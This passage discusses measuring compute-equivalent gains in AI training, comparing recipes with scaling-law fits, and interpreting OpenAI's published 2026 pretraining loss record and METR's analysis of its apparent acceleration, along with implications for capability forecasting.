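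Whether two recipes benefit equally from more compute depends on how the benefit is measured. If Q, like P, kept 70 per cent of its reducible loss (the loss above the floor) at each tenfold increase in compute, the two recipes would have the same exponent, but the first increase would lower Q's loss by 0.132 nats and P's by 0.120. A study should therefore specify whether "the same effect" means the same number of nats or the same proportion of reducible loss. The proportion depends on the estimated floor, which is often uncertain.

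Next, the researcher can rank the recipes at each budget and see whether the order changes. P and Q cross at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A sweep that stopped at 10²² would rank P first, and a laboratory that relied on it would choose the wrong recipe for its large run. If one recipe is best at every budget, the best-known-recipe effect is that recipe's fixed-recipe effect. The researcher can use the fitted curves to identify a possible crossing beyond the largest run, but would need a larger run to confirm it.

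The third check is the ratio of the spread in loss between recipes at one budget to the drop in loss from ten times more compute. At 10²² FLOP, P and Q differ by 0.040 nats, a third of the drop in P's loss from the tenfold increase. Compute alone predicts the loss fairly well when this ratio is small, but if it is above 1, the choice of recipe matters more than a tenfold increase in compute.

In Mertens and colleagues' regression on published models, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the major developers' models was 1.6 times the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Errors in the compute figures account for part of that gap.

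Patel and Han get a similar figure from an experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and six years of better model recipes had the effect of 3.7 times more. If the gains multiply, the newest combination performs as well as the oldest would with 44 times the compute, a gain of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

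A grid like this also shows whether the parts of a recipe depend on one another. Adding the separate effects of data and model recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The other 12 per cent includes random noise, so there is little sign that the newer models depended on the newer data. A forecaster could then use one term for each part of the recipe instead of one for every combination.

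But this doesn't show that the gains are the same at larger budgets. Patel and Han suspect that data filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If they are right, better data has a smaller compute-equivalent gain at the frontier than in their grid. Their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of the 10²³ FLOP needed to train a model like Delphi's largest.

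### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The post reports log-perplexity (average loss per token) for base models (models before post-training).

The evaluation organisation METR analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code, held out of training. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. METR fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date. In this fit, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

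The exact factor depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

OpenAI's chart provides two of the six items in the specification list, the outcome and the dates. Its horizontal axis is time, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it replaced with training FLOP. Budgets and recipes both changed between the models, so neither slope is an effect of compute under any of the four definitions.

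A scaling law can show how much the missing axis matters. Suppose that loss follows L = E + K/C^γ, where C now stands for effective compute, and that ln C grows by g a year. The loss then falls at a yearly rate of

γ × g × (L − E)

If g stays the same, this rate shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, so a forecaster with an older compute curve and steady growth in budgets would have expected a slowdown. For the loss to fall 7.1 times faster on the same curve, g has to be at least 7.1 times larger. Since g is the growth of a logarithm, what that means depends heavily on the growth before the break:

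| Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 2-fold | 140-fold |
| 4-fold | 19,000-fold |

The last row is hard to believe. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, either the curve itself changed or the measurement is flawed. The first row can be explained without assuming anything unusual.

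There is some reason to think OpenAI was near the top of the table. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs. gw isn't certain of this account but thinks it should be the default unless another explanation proves better.

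Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A forecaster who concluded from this that compute had stopped helping would have mistaken a period when OpenAI's pretraining stood still for evidence that compute has a small effect.

The measurement could also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that the sample of held-out code is small. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would make their loss fall faster on code than on other text.

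A check on open models makes the last worry less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base versions of 19 models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, correcting for their tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text barely changed the relationship between loss and capability. OpenAI's models may differ, but testing on code probably doesn't fully explain the break.

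### Forecasting after the break

A curve fitted to a 2023 recipe can still be accurate for that recipe, but it overestimates the best loss at a larger budget because M_t falls over time. An older compute curve is therefore more useful as an upper bound on the loss a competent developer should reach than as a central estimate, provided that the old recipe would have worked at the new scale and the fit holds there.

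The seven-fold steeper line isn't a safe replacement. If it reflects a backlog of improvements and idle chips, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used them up. If OpenAI is now discovering recipes faster, the steep fall could continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. These possibilities imply very different losses for 2028, and less than a year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish them.

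A forecast of capability needs another curve, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when publishing Anthropic's loss record. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The breaks in the two kinds of record don't coincide. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That change came well over a year before the break in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own index had a matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, which affects benchmark scores but not the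 loss.

The choice of capability measure also matters. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. It also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

Ivanov estimated that among the 19 open models, capability, measured by ECI score, rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss. That is about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open reasoning models, so a forecaster who converted loss into capability with a fixed formula would have missed about half of the yearly progress. It is unknown whether the same proportion holds for closed models.

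OpenAI could settle much of the question about its own loss with two extra training runs. One would use the 2026 recipe with an older model's budget, as in Davidson's second calculation. The other would use the older model's recipe with the 2026 budget, if that recipe still works at that scale. Together with OpenAI's two existing models, these runs would give the loss for both recipes at both budgets. OpenAI could then separate the effect of compute from the effect of the new recipe and see whether each depends on the other.
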